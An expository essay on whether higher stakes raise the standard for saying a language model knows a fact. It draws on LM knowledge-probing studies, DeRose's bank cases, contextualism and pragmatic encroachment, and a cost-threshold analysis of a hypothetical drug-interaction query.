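# Stakes and the Standard for Saying That a Language Model Knows Something

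## What is being claimed when someone says that a model knows something?

A knowledge attribution is a statement that someone or something knows that a given claim is true, such as "Ana knows the shop is shut" or "the chatbot knows that Lima is in Peru". Whoever makes the statement is the attributor, and the person or thing said to know is the subject. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, disagree about what makes such statements true. Since about 1990 they have disagreed partly about stakes, meaning how much someone would lose by relying on the claim if it were false. Some hold that it takes more to know something, or at least to count as knowing it, when the stakes are higher.

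Their examples were about people with cheques to deposit and flights to catch. The same question now comes up for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People grade a model by how much it knows, and they blame it more for a falsehood if they think it knew the statement was false. Both judgments depend on what "the model knows" means, and researchers have used the phrase to mean quite different things.

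### From filling a gap to answering every version of the question

Given a run of words, a language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Some older models instead predict a hidden word in the middle of a sentence. Developers train a model by having it make such predictions over an enormous body of text and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, when the predictions are poor. Further training turns it into a model that answers questions. Nobody enters a list of facts, but a model that is good at continuing "Dante was born in" will tend to produce "Florence", so it is natural to ask how many facts it has picked up this way.

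Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) gave an early definition in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*: a model knows a fact if it correctly predicts the missing word in a sentence that expresses the fact. They turned database entries into fill-in sentences and checked how highly each model ranked the right word among about 21,000 candidates. On a set of general questions, the best model, BERT-large, put the right word in its top ten 57.1% of the time, against 63.5% for a system built specially to extract facts from text. A top-ten score is a generous measure, because a student who offers ten cities for Dante's birthplace, Florence among them, does not know where Dante was born.

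A worse problem is that a model's answer can change with the wording. A model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but give Hamburg when the sentence starts "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". It is then unclear whether the model knows the capital of Germany. Later definitions try to deal with this in different ways.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) treats knowledge as a matter of degree. For each question, the researchers collect right answers and plausible wrong ones, and pair each right answer with each wrong one. The model's knowledge is the share of pairs in which it scores the right answer higher, so 1 is perfect knowledge. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe, a small classifier that the researchers train on the model's internal activity. In three small open models, knowledge measured from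 internal activity was on average 40% higher than knowledge measured from outputs. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, which counts as perfect knowledge on this definition, although the model did not produce that answer once in 1,000 attempts.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, where they distinguish encoding a fact from knowing it. A model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce the fact in at least one context that closely resembles the original source. It *knows* the fact only if it can answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, it must be able to say where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, with each question phrased two ways. They ask each question eight times, and the model passes if more than half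 of its gradable answers are right. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, but could not recall 25–33% of the facts when they had to answer without reasoning first. An estimate of how much GPT-5 knows could therefore change by a quarter or more depending on which definition is used.

Even this definition is strict only in requiring a model to handle rephrased questions. A model that answers each of the four questions correctly in five out of eight attempts still counts as knowing the fact. The pass mark of one half is also the same for every fact, which is reasonable in a study of recall but would be odd for a question about medicines. None of the definitions so far depends on what happens if the answer is wrong.

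### What philosophers and computer scientists accept

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) thought that other researchers had been using the word "somewhat haphazardly". They took five definitions of knowledge from epistemology, adapted each to language models, and asked philosophers and computer scientists to rate their agreement with each on a scale from 1 to 5. In the table, "for" means a rating of 4 or 5 and "against" means a rating of 1 or 2.

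| What it takes to know a claim | Version for a language model | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief that coheres with one's other beliefs | The claim is true, and the model has high confidence in it and in everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it | 49% against | 52% for |
| Justified true belief | The claim is true, the model has high confidence in it, and there is a rationale that people can inspect | 47% for, 34% against | 57% for |
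| Knowledge is basic and has no simpler parts | The claim is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% against | 57% against |
| True belief that comes from intellectual virtue | The claim is true, the model has high confidence in it, and only an aim at truth causes this | 62% for | 57% for |
| Belief that helps one make correct predictions | The model probably has a coherent true belief in the claim and in its relevant consequences | 60% against | 36% against, 31% for |

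They sometimes match definitions to philosophers loosely. For instance, they cite Robert Nozick for justified true belief, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* (2007) connects him with a different condition, that one would not hold the belief if it were false. This does not matter much for the comparison, because the definitions are useful regardless of who held them.

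A small test that Fierro and colleagues ran on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, shows how much the choice of definition matters. They tested the claim that platypuses are mammals. The model agreed with the claim and agreed that platypuses have fur, but it also answered that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the model does not have coherent true belief here, since those last two answers imply that platypuses aren't mammals. But the model gave a correct step-by-step explanation when asked for one, so it does know the claim in the sense of justified true belief. It also knows the claim in the predictive sense, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is right nearly all the time.

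The failing mark seems harsh, because many people who know that a platypus is a mammal would also say that mammals don't lay eggs. They would mean that mammals generally don't, which is consistent with the platypus being a mammal that does. Hardly anyone would know anything if knowledge required consistency with every consequence of everything one says.

The survey also asked about models directly, and 54% of the philosophers said that language models do not know anything at present, while 11% said that they do. Computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. When asked whether such models could know things in theory, 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists said yes. Only 22% of the philosophers rejected the idea that a non-human entity can know something, so their doubts were not about non-humans as such.

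The survey had 105 respondents (the abstract rounds this to 100), including about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, too few for a gap of a few points between the groups to be meaningful. The gap on whether current models know anything is much too big to dismiss for that reason, though it is about the models of 2024. The survey also left out the demanding part of the coherence definition, which concerns consequences, so respondents judged a simpler definition than the one in the table. Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in their wording of the predictive definition put some people off.

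Some writers would rather not say that models know things. The overview *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal by Yildirim and Paul to speak instead of "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that are good enough for useful predictions but lack a human grasp of concepts. It also reports the view of Goddu and colleagues that current models have no genuine beliefs. *The Polite Liar* (2025) sets the issue aside and focuses on whether people receive a model's output as a justified and reliable statement. If a chatbot says a parcel will arrive on Tuesday but has no access to the tracking data, its assertion is unjustified regardless of what is happening inside it.

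How to test whether a model believes something is a large, separate question. Someone who speaks only of instrumental knowledge still faces the problem of stakes, because they must decide how reliable the statistical connection has to be, and whether it has to be more reliable when a patient's health depends on it.

### Two Fridays at the bank

The standard illustration of that problem is a pair of stories the philosopher Keith DeRose published in 1992. *Against Contextualism* (Gage, 2013) reprints both.

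In the low-stakes story, DeRose and his wife are driving home on a Friday afternoon and plan to stop at the bank to deposit their paychecks. The lines inside are very long, and nothing much depends on depositing the money right away, so he suggests coming back on Saturday morning. His wife points out that the bank may be closed then, as many banks are. "No, I know it'll be open," he replies. He was there on a Saturday two weeks ago, and it stays open until noon.

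In the high-stakes story, it is also a Friday with long lines, and he makes the same suggestion, again based on his visit two Saturdays earlier. But the couple have just written a very large and very important check, which will bounce and leave them in a very bad situation if their paychecks are not in the account before Monday morning. The bank is closed on Sunday. His wife reminds him of all this, points out that banks do change their hours, and asks whether he knows that the bank will be open tomorrow. He is as confident as he was in the other story, but he answers, "Well, no. I'd better go in and make sure."

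Most readers find both replies natural. This is puzzling because the husband has the same memory of the same visit in each story, and DeRose stipulates that his confidence has not dropped. If he knew on one Friday, it is unclear why he would not know on the other.

One response is to deny that the husband has the same evidence in both stories. Gage argues that the wife's reminders are themselves evidence, because when a sensible person you trust is plainly worried that the bank will be closed, you have some reason to worry too. Even if one accepts the stories as told, one cannot tell whether the husband's stakes matter because he is the attributor or because he is the subject, since he is talking about himself and so is both. By 2011, DeRose himself preferred to base the argument on cases in which one person speaks about what another knows.

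### The same question from a curious reader and from a hospital

A language model lets us build a cleaner pair of cases. Suppose that a model is right 97% of the time on questions about whether two drugs can be taken together. A reader who takes neither drug asks it about a particular pair out of curiosity, and it answers that they are safe together. Then a hospital about to give both drugs to a patient asks it the same question in the same words and gets the same answer. Suppose also that the answer is true, since nobody can know a falsehood. Does the model know that the drugs are safe together?

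Nothing about the subject, the model, varies here. The hospital's message does not mention the patient, so the model has no worried spouse to learn from, and the same text given to the same parameters produces the same probabilities. The subject is also separate from the attributor, because the reader or the hospital is the one who says that the model knows.

The 97% is an assumption, and real figures depend heavily on what counts as "such questions". Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, gave the September 2025 version of GPT-5 the medication lists of intensive-care patients and compared its warnings with those of a standard reference tool. For the 84 patients with a serious interaction according to that tool, GPT-5 and the tool agreed on how serious it was in 65.5% of cases. A severity label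 is harder to get right than a yes-or-no answer, and the tool can itself be wrong.

*Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* (Blotske, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested three older and smaller models. The models picked the interacting drug out of two candidates between 81.5% and 86.6% of the time, but found the interacting pair in a list of four to six drugs only 68.6% to 80.0% of the time. Their answers also varied when the researchers repeated a question. Models have improved since, but for any model, a figure such as 97% describes accuracy across a class of questions. It is a good guide to one answer only if the question is typical of the class and nobody knows anything more specific about it.

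### When is 97% enough?

Granting the 97%, whether to act on the answer is a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right. Relying on it gains *G* if it is right and loses *L* if it is wrong, both measured against what would happen if one did not rely on it. The expected value of relying is then

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

and the expected value of not relying is zero. So relying is better when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. Adding *pL* to both sides gives *p*(*G* + *L*) > *L*, and therefore

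*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the cost threshold. If the probability that a claim is right is above this threshold, relying on the claim is better than not relying on it.

Suppose the curious reader gains 1 from a right answer and loses 9 from a wrong one. The threshold is 9/10, or 0.90. At 97%, the expected value of relying on the answer is 0.97 − 0.27 = 0.70, so the reader does well to accept it. Suppose the hospital also gains 1 from a right answer but loses 99 from a wrong one. The threshold is then 99/100, or 0.99, and the expected value is 0.97 − 2.97 = −2, so the hospital should not rely on the answer. Only the ratio of *L* to *G* matters, and for a model that is right 97% of the time, the break-even point comes when the loss from an error is about 32 times the gain from a right answer.

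Doctors have a version of this rule, which *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces to a 1975 article by Pauker and Kassirer in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on when to treat a patient who may or may not have a disease. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) say that the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Replacing *B* with *G* and *H* with *L*, then multiplying top and bottom by *L*, gives *L*/(*G* + *L*) again.

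Pauker and Kassirer's analysis assumes that the doctor has no further test to order. A hospital usually can check further, by looking up the two drugs in its interaction software. If that takes a minute, relying on the model saves only that minute, so *G* is smaller. A quick check therefore raises the threshold, just as a more harmful error does. With *G* at 0.1 and *L* still at 99, the threshold rises to about 0.999.

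The threshold also depends on the answer and how it will be used, so a model has no single threshold. If the model had warned the hospital against the combination, a mistake would have meant a needless change of prescription. That is often a much smaller loss, so 97% might have been enough. *G* and *L* depend on the patient as well as the pharmacology. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how much the individual patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease, so two patients with the same illness can reasonably have different thresholds.

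### Where the stakes could come in

The word "know" does not occur in that derivation. The derivation establishes that the reader may rely on the answer and the hospital may not, but it leaves open whether the model knows the answer. These two questions are easy to confuse. The philosopher Stewart Cohen, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes on a similar case about a flight itinerary, found it hard to make sense of saying that someone knows a thing "but still, we need to check further". A pharmacist who said "the model knows these are safe together, but we'd better look it up" would sound a little strange in the same way.

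The stakes could matter in three ways. They could change what "the model knows" means, so that it is a more demanding claim when the hospital makes it than when the reader does. They could change whether the subject knows something, so that a subject with more to lose needs to be in a better epistemic position to know the same thing. Or they could change only how much proof people demand before they accept or say that the model knows, while the meaning of "knows" and the facts about who knows what stay the same.

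Contextualism holds that stakes affect what a speaker means by "knows", and *Contextual Epistemic Logic* (2009) lists Cohen, DeRose and David Lewis among its defenders. Pragmatic encroachment holds that stakes, usually the subject's own, affect whether the subject knows, and the same work names John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley as defenders. Invariantism holds that "knows" means the same in every speaker's context. Its classic form adds that stakes never affect whether someone knows, so they can affect only how much proof people demand.

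"Raising the bar" for a model can mean raising either of two standards, which can change independently. The standard for knowing is how strong the model's epistemic position must be for "it knows" to be true. The standard of proof is how much evidence people require before they accept or announce that the model knows something, believes something, or lied.

A simplified case shows the difference. Suppose that knowing the answers to drug questions just means being right at least 95% of the time. A model answers 97 of 100 test questions correctly. The usual 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 92% to 99%, so it may well fall short of the standard. A cautious hospital could refuse to say that the model knows the answers and ask for a bigger test. If the model then gets 9,700 right out of 10,000, the interval narrows to between 96.7% and 97.3%, and the hospital should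 be satisfied, because the added evidence meets its high standard of proof.

Suppose instead that the hospital holds that knowing takes 99% accuracy when patients are involved. The results on the 10,000 questions then show that the model does not know, and testing it on another 100,000 would only make that more certain. The hospital needs a better model. Either hospital might naturally say "We can't say that it knows," so a supplier who hears this has to find out whether the hospital wants more evidence or higher accuracy before deciding whether to spend money on testing or on training.

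## Does the word "know" demand more when the speaker has more to lose?

A hospital might require 99% accuracy before it says that a model knows something, while a developer might accept 95%. Contextualists think the two can both be right about what knowing takes, because they make different claims when they use the word "know", just as two people in different cities do when each says "It's raining".

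### A thesis about sentences

Contextualism is about sentences that contain the word "know", and leaves open what knowledge is. The sentence "I'm hungry" is true when a hungry person says it and false when someone says it after a large lunch, because the two speakers have said different things. Whether a person is hungry doesn't depend on who is talking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an entry that Patrick Rysiew revised in August 2026, describes "know" in the same way. If "Smith knows that the flight stops in Chicago" is true when one person says it and false when another does, they have expressed different propositions, one of which is true only if Smith meets a higher standard. Smith's evidence and reliability are the same in both cases.

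Stewart Cohen published the Smith example in 1999. Mary and John are at the Los Angeles airport, thinking of taking a flight to New York. They have to meet a very important business contact at the Chicago airport, so they want to know whether the flight stops there. They overhear someone ask a passenger, Smith, whether he knows. Smith looks at the itinerary from his travel agent and says he knows it stops in Chicago. Mary points out that the itinerary could contain a misprint or the airline could have changed the schedule at the last minute. She and John agree that Smith doesn't really know, and they go to check with the airline.

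If Smith spoke falsely, then hardly anyone knows anything from reading a timetable. If Mary and John spoke falsely, they should have said that Smith knows but that they still need to check, and Cohen finds that kind of remark hard to make sense of. He concludes that all three spoke truly, because Smith meets the everyday standard he had in mind but fails the stricter one Mary and John had in mind.

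This case is cleaner than the one about the husband at the bank because the attributors are separate from the subject. But Mary and John have more to lose than Smith does, and Mary has also brought up misprints, so we cannot tell from the case alone whether the standard rose because of the meeting or because she mentioned misprints.

### What raises the standard?

Cohen's own answer is a *rule of salience*. Justification comes in degrees, and "Smith knows" is true only if his reasons are good enough to rule out the possibilities of error that are salient to the speakers. Once Mary has mentioned misprints, Smith needs reasons that rule them out, and he can't get those from the itinerary itself.

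DeRose's *rule of sensitivity* uses a condition from Nozick. A belief is sensitive if the person, using the same method, would not have held it had it been false. Under the rule, when someone says that a subject knows or doesn't know something, the standard tends to rise until only a sensitive belief about it counts as knowledge. Smith's belief that the flight stops in Chicago is probably sensitive, because the itinerary of a direct flight would probably not have listed a stop. But his belief that the itinerary has no misprint is not sensitive, because he would trust a misprinted itinerary just as much. So if Mary says "He doesn't know that it isn't a misprint", she raises the standard to one that Smith doesn't meet, and by that standard he doesn't know that the flight stops in Chicago either.

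Mark Heller's version is the easiest to apply to a language model. He holds that the attributor's context determines how reliable a belief-forming process has to be, so a process that is right 97% of the time can be reliable enough in one conversation and not in another.

Lewis (1996) gives the most exact definition in *Elusive knowledge*. A subject knows that P if and only if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which P is false, except those that "we are properly ignoring". Piazza and Dolcini (2020) restate this as a claim about the word "know" in *Possibilities Regained*. Someone satisfies "knows that P" in a given context if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which P is false, except those that people in that context properly ignore.

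"We" are the people discussing the subject's knowledge. Lewis imagines detectives who conclude that when a man bought a gun, he already knew he could be blackmailed. The man is a professional sceptic who ignores almost no possibility, however far-fetched. The detectives ignore the far-fetched ones, so they can truly say that he knew.

Evidence eliminates a possibility if the subject's experience and memory would have been different had that possibility been real. For a language model, something else has to take the place of experience and memory, such as its prompt and parameters. If the two drugs did interact and the medical literature were full of warnings, training would have given the model different parameters, so its evidence eliminates that possibility. But if the drugs interacted and nobody had noticed, the model's parameters would be the same, so its evidence doesn't eliminate that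 possibility. Whether "it knows that they are safe together" is true therefore depends on whether the people discussing the model may ignore the possibility of an unnoticed interaction.

Lewis gives several rules for which possibilities people may ignore. They may never ignore the possibility that is actually true, which is why nobody can know a falsehood. They also may not ignore a possibility that the subject believes, or ought to believe, to a sufficient degree. That degree depends on the stakes, and it may be low when an error would be disastrous. Even in a murder trial, jurors can ignore the possibility that a marvellously well-trained dog fired the shot, but perhaps not if the victim's mortal enemy was the world's greatest dog trainer.

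Lewis also has a *rule of attention*, which says that people are not ignoring a possibility if they are attending to it. This makes the standard very easy to raise, since anyone could make it false to say that anyone knows anything by mentioning possibilities such as hallucinogens in the tap water. Blome-Tillmann improves on this in *Knowledge and Presuppositions* by replacing attention with what speakers presuppose, meaning what they treat as common ground in the way they talk. They may not ignore a possibility that is compatible with their presuppositions. If someone at a hospital meeting asks whether hackers have altered the drug database, and everybody goes on talking as if they haven't, the standard stays the same. Blome-Tillmann later gave counterexamples to his own view in *Presuppositional Epistemic Contextualism and the Problem of Known Presuppositions*, based on the fact that speakers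 sometimes know that what they presuppose is true, and he proposed a further rule to deal with them.

Of these rules, only Lewis's rule about degrees of belief mentions stakes. The others make stakes matter indirectly, since people with a lot to lose tend to think and talk more about what could go wrong. But if salience alone sets the standard, hospital staff who never consider the possibility of error use a lax standard. They may then speak truly when they say that the model knows, however great the danger to patients, which is an uncomfortable result.

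### The argument from assertion

In 2002, DeRose gave an argument for contextualism that does not rest on anyone's reaction to airports or banks. It starts from the knowledge norm of assertion, which Timothy Williamson states as "One must: assert *p* only if one knows *p*". The argument has three steps:

1. A speaker's epistemic position is good enough for asserting a claim if and only if she knows the claim.
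2. How good her position must be for asserting it varies with the context.
3. So how good her position must be for "I know it" to be true also varies with the context.

The way people challenge each other gives Step 1 some support. "How do you know?" is a natural response to "Denise is in her office", but Montminy and Skolits (2014) point out in *Defending the Coherence of Contextualism* that it is an odd response to "I think she's in her office". Matt Weiner, one of the norm's critics, thinks that a rule to assert only what is true, together with general rules of conversation, explains the same facts.

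Step 1 also uses "if and only if", while Williamson's rule uses just "only if". Suppose a hospital's pharmacists needed more than knowledge before they told a doctor that two drugs were safe together. The standard for asserting this could then rise while the standard for knowing it stayed the same. DeRose assumes that assertion has no such extra requirement.

Adam Leite (2007), in *How to Link Assertion and Knowledge Without Going Contextualist*, accepts step 2 and gives a good example of it. Over drinks in his back yard, he says that Kerry will win the election, and nobody minds. When his six-year-old son really wants to know who will win, he should say that he doesn't know but thinks it will be Kerry.

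The same example shows what is wrong with step 3. None of the friends thinks that he knows Kerry will win. They let the remark pass because nobody cares much, over drinks, whether people keep to the norm. Leite compares this with playing chess with his son, who may take back bad moves. They are still playing chess, and breaking its rules is fine given why they are playing. So "good enough for asserting" means in step 1 that the speaker satisfies the norm, but in step 2 that nobody could reasonably object. The second can vary with the context while the first stays fixed.

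Leite's objection defeats DeRose's argument but does not refute contextualism. It works best for relaxed settings, where people say more than they know. In tense settings, people say "I don't know" instead of just keeping quiet, and that statement would often be false if the standard for knowing had stayed the same. Leite agrees that invariantists have to account for this. But even a sound version of DeRose's argument would not support contextualism in particular, because in "I know it", as in the bank stories, the person attributing knowledge is also the person said to have it.

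### One model and two true reports

Suppose a developer has tested the model that is right 97% of the time about drug pairs. He writes on the company's blog, for curious readers, that the model knows that two particular drugs are safe together, which they are. A hospital's auditor looks at the same test and the same answer and reports that the model does not know this. If "know" requires 95% reliability in the developer's context and 99% in the auditor's, both statements are true.

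The hospital's purchasing manager then reads both reports. If she thinks they contradict each other, she will look for an error or a lie that isn't there. If she trusts the developer and tells the wards that the model knows the drugs are safe together, her statement is false even though the developer's identical statement was true, because the hospital's standard applies to her memo. The editor of a trivia site who repeats the auditor's "it doesn't know" makes the opposite mistake, and might drop a feature that suits his readers.

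The auditor cannot easily agree with the developer either. By any standard, if the model knows that the drugs are safe together, they are safe together. So if the auditor knew, by her own standard, that the developer's report was true, she could deduce that the drugs were safe together, and would know that by her own standard too. But she wants to look the drugs up because she does not know that they are safe together. Therefore she does not know, by her own standard, that the developer's report is true.

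Montminy and Skolits discuss this as a threat to the coherence of contextualism. Their example is a contextualist philosopher who takes seriously the possibility that she has no hands. They answer that contextualists need not assert their theory and can put it forward more weakly, as people do when they add "I think". Anthony Brueckner and Christopher Buford had proposed a different solution, which suits the auditor better. She can say that *if* the drugs are safe together, then what the developer wrote is true. Montminy and Skolits object that someone who doubts the claim itself will usually have equal doubts about the other person's standard and evidence. This objection is persuasive when the doubt is about whether anyone has hands, but much less so here, because the auditor can read the developer's pass mark and test results without knowing whether this answer is among the 3% that are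 wrong.

All this assumes that the blog has only curious readers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Henderson, who defends "gate-keeping contextualism", thinks that a main purpose of saying "she knows" is to certify someone as a good source of information. A speaker who does this within one practical project should use that project's standard, but one who certifies a source for general use should make sure that it can rule out every alternative that would matter to anyone who might rely on it, including people with a great deal to lose. Anyone can read a blog, including hospital staff, so on Henderson's account the developer's claim was probably false, and he should have met the hospital's standard or said whom he was writing for.

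### Could speakers fail to notice?

If "know" worked like this, we would expect people to be aware of it. Stephen Schiffer finds it implausible that we get "bamboozled by our own words" in this way. People can quickly clear up confusion about "flat". If someone says that Kansas is flat and a friend points to a small hill, he can explain that he meant there were few mountains. John Hawthorne observes that people have very few explanations of this kind for "know". A developer who told the auditor "I only meant that it knows by the standards of a blog" would seem to be backing down.

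DeRose replies that many people must be confused whichever theory is right, because people will disagree about whether a sceptic who says "You don't know that you have hands" contradicts someone who says in daily life that they do know this. Cohen adds that dependence on context is obvious with "I", harder to see with "flat", and harder still with "know".

These replies make it easier to believe that speakers are unaware of the shift, but they weaken the evidence that it happens. That evidence is that people adjust their use of "know" to the situation, supposedly because they have some grasp of how the word works. If they still cannot recognise the shift after a philosopher has explained it, it is less likely that such a grasp guides what they say. Rysiew has raised this objection to contextualism, and it is probably the most damaging one.

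Some philosophers have tried to keep the advantages of contextualism without letting the meaning of "know" shift. Pynn (2015), in *Pragmatic Contextualism*, suggests that "know" always has the same undemanding meaning, but that speakers in strict settings use it to assert something narrower. When a mother tells a child with a nasty scrape "You're not going to die", she asserts that he won't die of the scrape, though her words literally mean that he is immortal. In the same way, the auditor's sentence would be literally false, but what she asserted would be true. Pynn also describes *nonindexical contextualism*, on which everyone who says "the model knows" expresses the same proposition, but that proposition is true by one standard and false by another. On either view, the purchasing manager would still have to find out which standard each writer was using.

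### Passing knowledge claims on

When you report that a colleague said "I'm hungry", you change "I" to "she", but people don't adjust "know" in this way. The purchasing manager would naturally write "the developer says that the model knows", and critics of contextualism take this as evidence that the word means the same for everyone. Williamson and Hawthorne raise a related worry about memory and testimony, since someone who notes that "the model knows this" may reread the note when a different standard applies.

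Lundbjerg Moeller (2015), in *Consuming knowledge claims across contexts*, replies that contextualists have no special problem here, because new evidence can always destroy knowledge, which makes it hard for everyone to get useful information from knowledge claims made elsewhere. A trial published since the blog post, for example, might have found an interaction between the two drugs. This is true, but readers can see from the post's date that there may be new evidence, while they have no such sign of the standard its writer applied for "know". De Brasi, in *Contextualism and Testimony*, argues that contextualism often makes it too hard to gain knowledge from testimony. That counts against the theory only if people do learn easily and safely from each other's knowledge claims. If they often go wrong, as the purchasing manager did, contextualism explains why.

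### Does contextualism change the subject?

Much of the appeal of contextualism has come from its answer to scepticism. The sceptic argues that you don't know you aren't a bodiless brain in a vat being fed false experiences, and that if you don't know this, you don't know you have hands. Contextualists reply that this conclusion is true only by the extreme standard that talk of vats introduces, so it doesn't conflict with your everyday claim to know you have hands.

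Richard Feldman and Hilary Kornblith object that the sceptic was asking about ordinary standards, and doubts that our evidence meets even those. Ernest Sosa complains that contextualists have moved from talking about knowledge to talking about the word "know". Even if people speak truly when they say "I know" in daily life, it does not follow that they know anything in the sense philosophers were asking about. Cohen answers that scepticism is troubling because it suggests that our everyday claims to know have been false all along, and that contextualism shows how they could be true even though the sceptic's premises also seem true.

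A developer can change the subject in the same way. A skeptic may suspect that the model has only learned how people write about drugs and does not know any pharmacology. The developer doesn't address her suspicion by replying that the model knows pharmacology by the standard of the blog. She doubts that any degree of accuracy is enough for knowledge, so raising the standard from 95% to 99% wouldn't answer her either.

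The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "far from settled" how well contextualism deals with scepticism. It also says that the objections give reason to reject the view only if cases like the one at the airport have another good explanation. Critics have proposed several explanations that keep the meaning of "know" fixed, but all are contentious. Turri dismisses contextualism as "an idle hypothesis", drawing on a series of behavioural experiments.

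### Would it help to state the standard?

The developer and the auditor could avoid their apparent conflict by writing that the model "knows, at an error rate of 3%". Kent Bach points out that contextualists have no grounds for forbidding sentences like "I know it by this standard but not by that one". Such sentences sound strange in conversation, but a technical writer can define a term and use it consistently, as Calderon and colleagues did when they required right answers to four questions about each fact. The purchasing manager would then see that the two writers agree about the model's accuracy and differ only about whether it is good enough.

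A percentage alone doesn't give enough information, though. Lewis imagines that Ted and Fred are looking for his cat, Possum, in the study. Ted has searched the desk drawers and Fred has searched the file drawers. Each has ruled out places the other hasn't, so each knows better in one respect that Possum is not in the study, but neither knows it better overall. Similarly, one test might show that a model's answers stay accurate when the questions are reworded, and another that its answers are accurate for rarely prescribed drugs. Both tests could give an error rate of 3%, but they rule out different mistakes. A useful statement of the standard therefore has to describe the questions and how the testers asked them.

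It is also unclear whether a speaker can truthfully say that a model "knows" something while stating its error rate. Lewis holds that you do not know that your lottery ticket will lose, however many tickets there are. Some ticket will win, and the possibility that yours does is so similar to that outcome that you may not ignore it. Likewise, if 3% of a model's answers are wrong and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, the possibility that a given answer is wrong closely resembles the actual errors. A reader who has just seen the 3% figure can hardly ignore that possibility, so on Lewis's account, stating the error rate may make it false to say that the model knows. Heller's account more easily allows the claim, because it requires only that the process that produces the answer be reliable enough.

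Researchers can also settle what counts as knowledge before they bring in the stakes. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) gave models material that contradicted advanced knowledge they "provably hold", and varied how much real-world harm could result. The paper predicted that the stakes would affect how openly a model handles the conflict, and it verified the model's knowledge separately. Readers can follow such a study without taking a view on what "know" means in ordinary English.

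It is simplest to leave the word "know" out of the hospital's decision. Lewis himself calls knowledge attributions "a very sloppy way of conveying very incomplete information", and excuses them because they are easy and quick. If the developer reports the model's error rate on questions like the hospital's, the auditor can compare it with the highest rate the hospital can accept given the stakes, without deciding whether the model "knows" the answers.

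## Is it harder to know when more hangs on it, and whose stakes would count for a model?

Defenders of pragmatic encroachment think the auditor's comparison also helps determine whether someone knows something. Suppose a hospital pharmacist and a curious reader have both read the model's answer that two drugs are safe together. If the pharmacist has too much at stake to rely on answers that are right 97% of the time, on this view she does not know that the drugs are safe together. The reader has less at stake and may know it on the same evidence.

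This differs from contextualism because "know" keeps one meaning. The pharmacist and the reader differ in whether they know, much as two people with equal savings can differ in whether they can afford to retire. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath call the opposing view purism. Purists hold that if two people have equally strong epistemic positions on a claim, then either both are in a position to know it or neither is, as Pritchard quotes them in *Engel on Pragmatic Encroachment and Epistemic Value* (2015). Hawthorne and Stanley also reject purism. In *Precis Of Knowledge And Practical Interests* (2007), Stanley observes that when a person is in a risky situation and the outcome depends on her belief, we often feel she must be in a particularly good epistemic position to know.

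### From knowing to acting

Fantl and McGrath argued for their view in 2002 with a story about a train, which Kim (2017) retells in *Pragmatic encroachment in epistemology*. Jeremy is at a station in Boston, on his way to Providence for a vacation. He idly asks a man whether the train makes all the little stops, such as Foxboro, and the man says yes, because that's what he heard when he bought his ticket. Matt, who urgently needs to get to Foxboro, overhears them and thinks the man may have misheard. Jeremy seems to know that the train stops at Foxboro, but Matt should check.

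The argument is easier to examine with the drug example, where the cost threshold was 0.90 for the reader and 0.99 for the hospital.

1. If the pharmacist knows that the drugs are safe together, she may act as if they are, by giving them to the patient.
2. She may not do this, because 97% is below her threshold.
3. So she does not know that they are safe together.
4. The reader may act as if they are safe together, because 97% is above his threshold, and he does know it.
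5. The two have the same evidence, so whether someone knows can depend on the stakes.

Step 2 is a judgment about what the pharmacist may do, and almost everyone would agree with it. The argument doesn't rely on how anyone uses the word "know". That is an advantage over the contextualists' argument, which relies on what speakers would say in the airport and bank examples.

Step 4 assumes that the reader knows something that has a 3% chance of being false, and some people will refuse to call that knowledge. Raising the accuracy doesn't remove the problem, because relying on an answer still stops being worthwhile once *L*/*G* exceeds *p*/(1 − *p*). For a model that is right 99.99% of the time, this happens when the loss from an error is more than 9,999 times the gain from a right answer. Only infallibilism, the view that knowing a claim requires a perfect epistemic position, such as a probability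 of 1, avoids the problem completely. In *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment*, Fantl and McGrath (2019) write that they would gladly give up the claim that knowledge depends on stakes if someone could defend infallibilism. They know of no adequate defence, so they accept pragmatic encroachment "reluctantly".

Most of the dispute is about step 1. In *Knowledge and Action*, Hawthorne and Stanley describe a standard picture on which step 1 is false, because rational people maximise expected value given their credences, and knowledge plays no part. The derivation of the cost threshold fits that picture, but Hawthorne and Stanley think the picture leaves out a real connection between knowledge and action. *Must We Act Only on What We Know?* quotes their own principle, that when a choice depends on a claim, it is appropriate to treat the claim as a reason for acting if and only if you know it. Step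 1 needs only the part that says knowing the claim is enough to make this appropriate.

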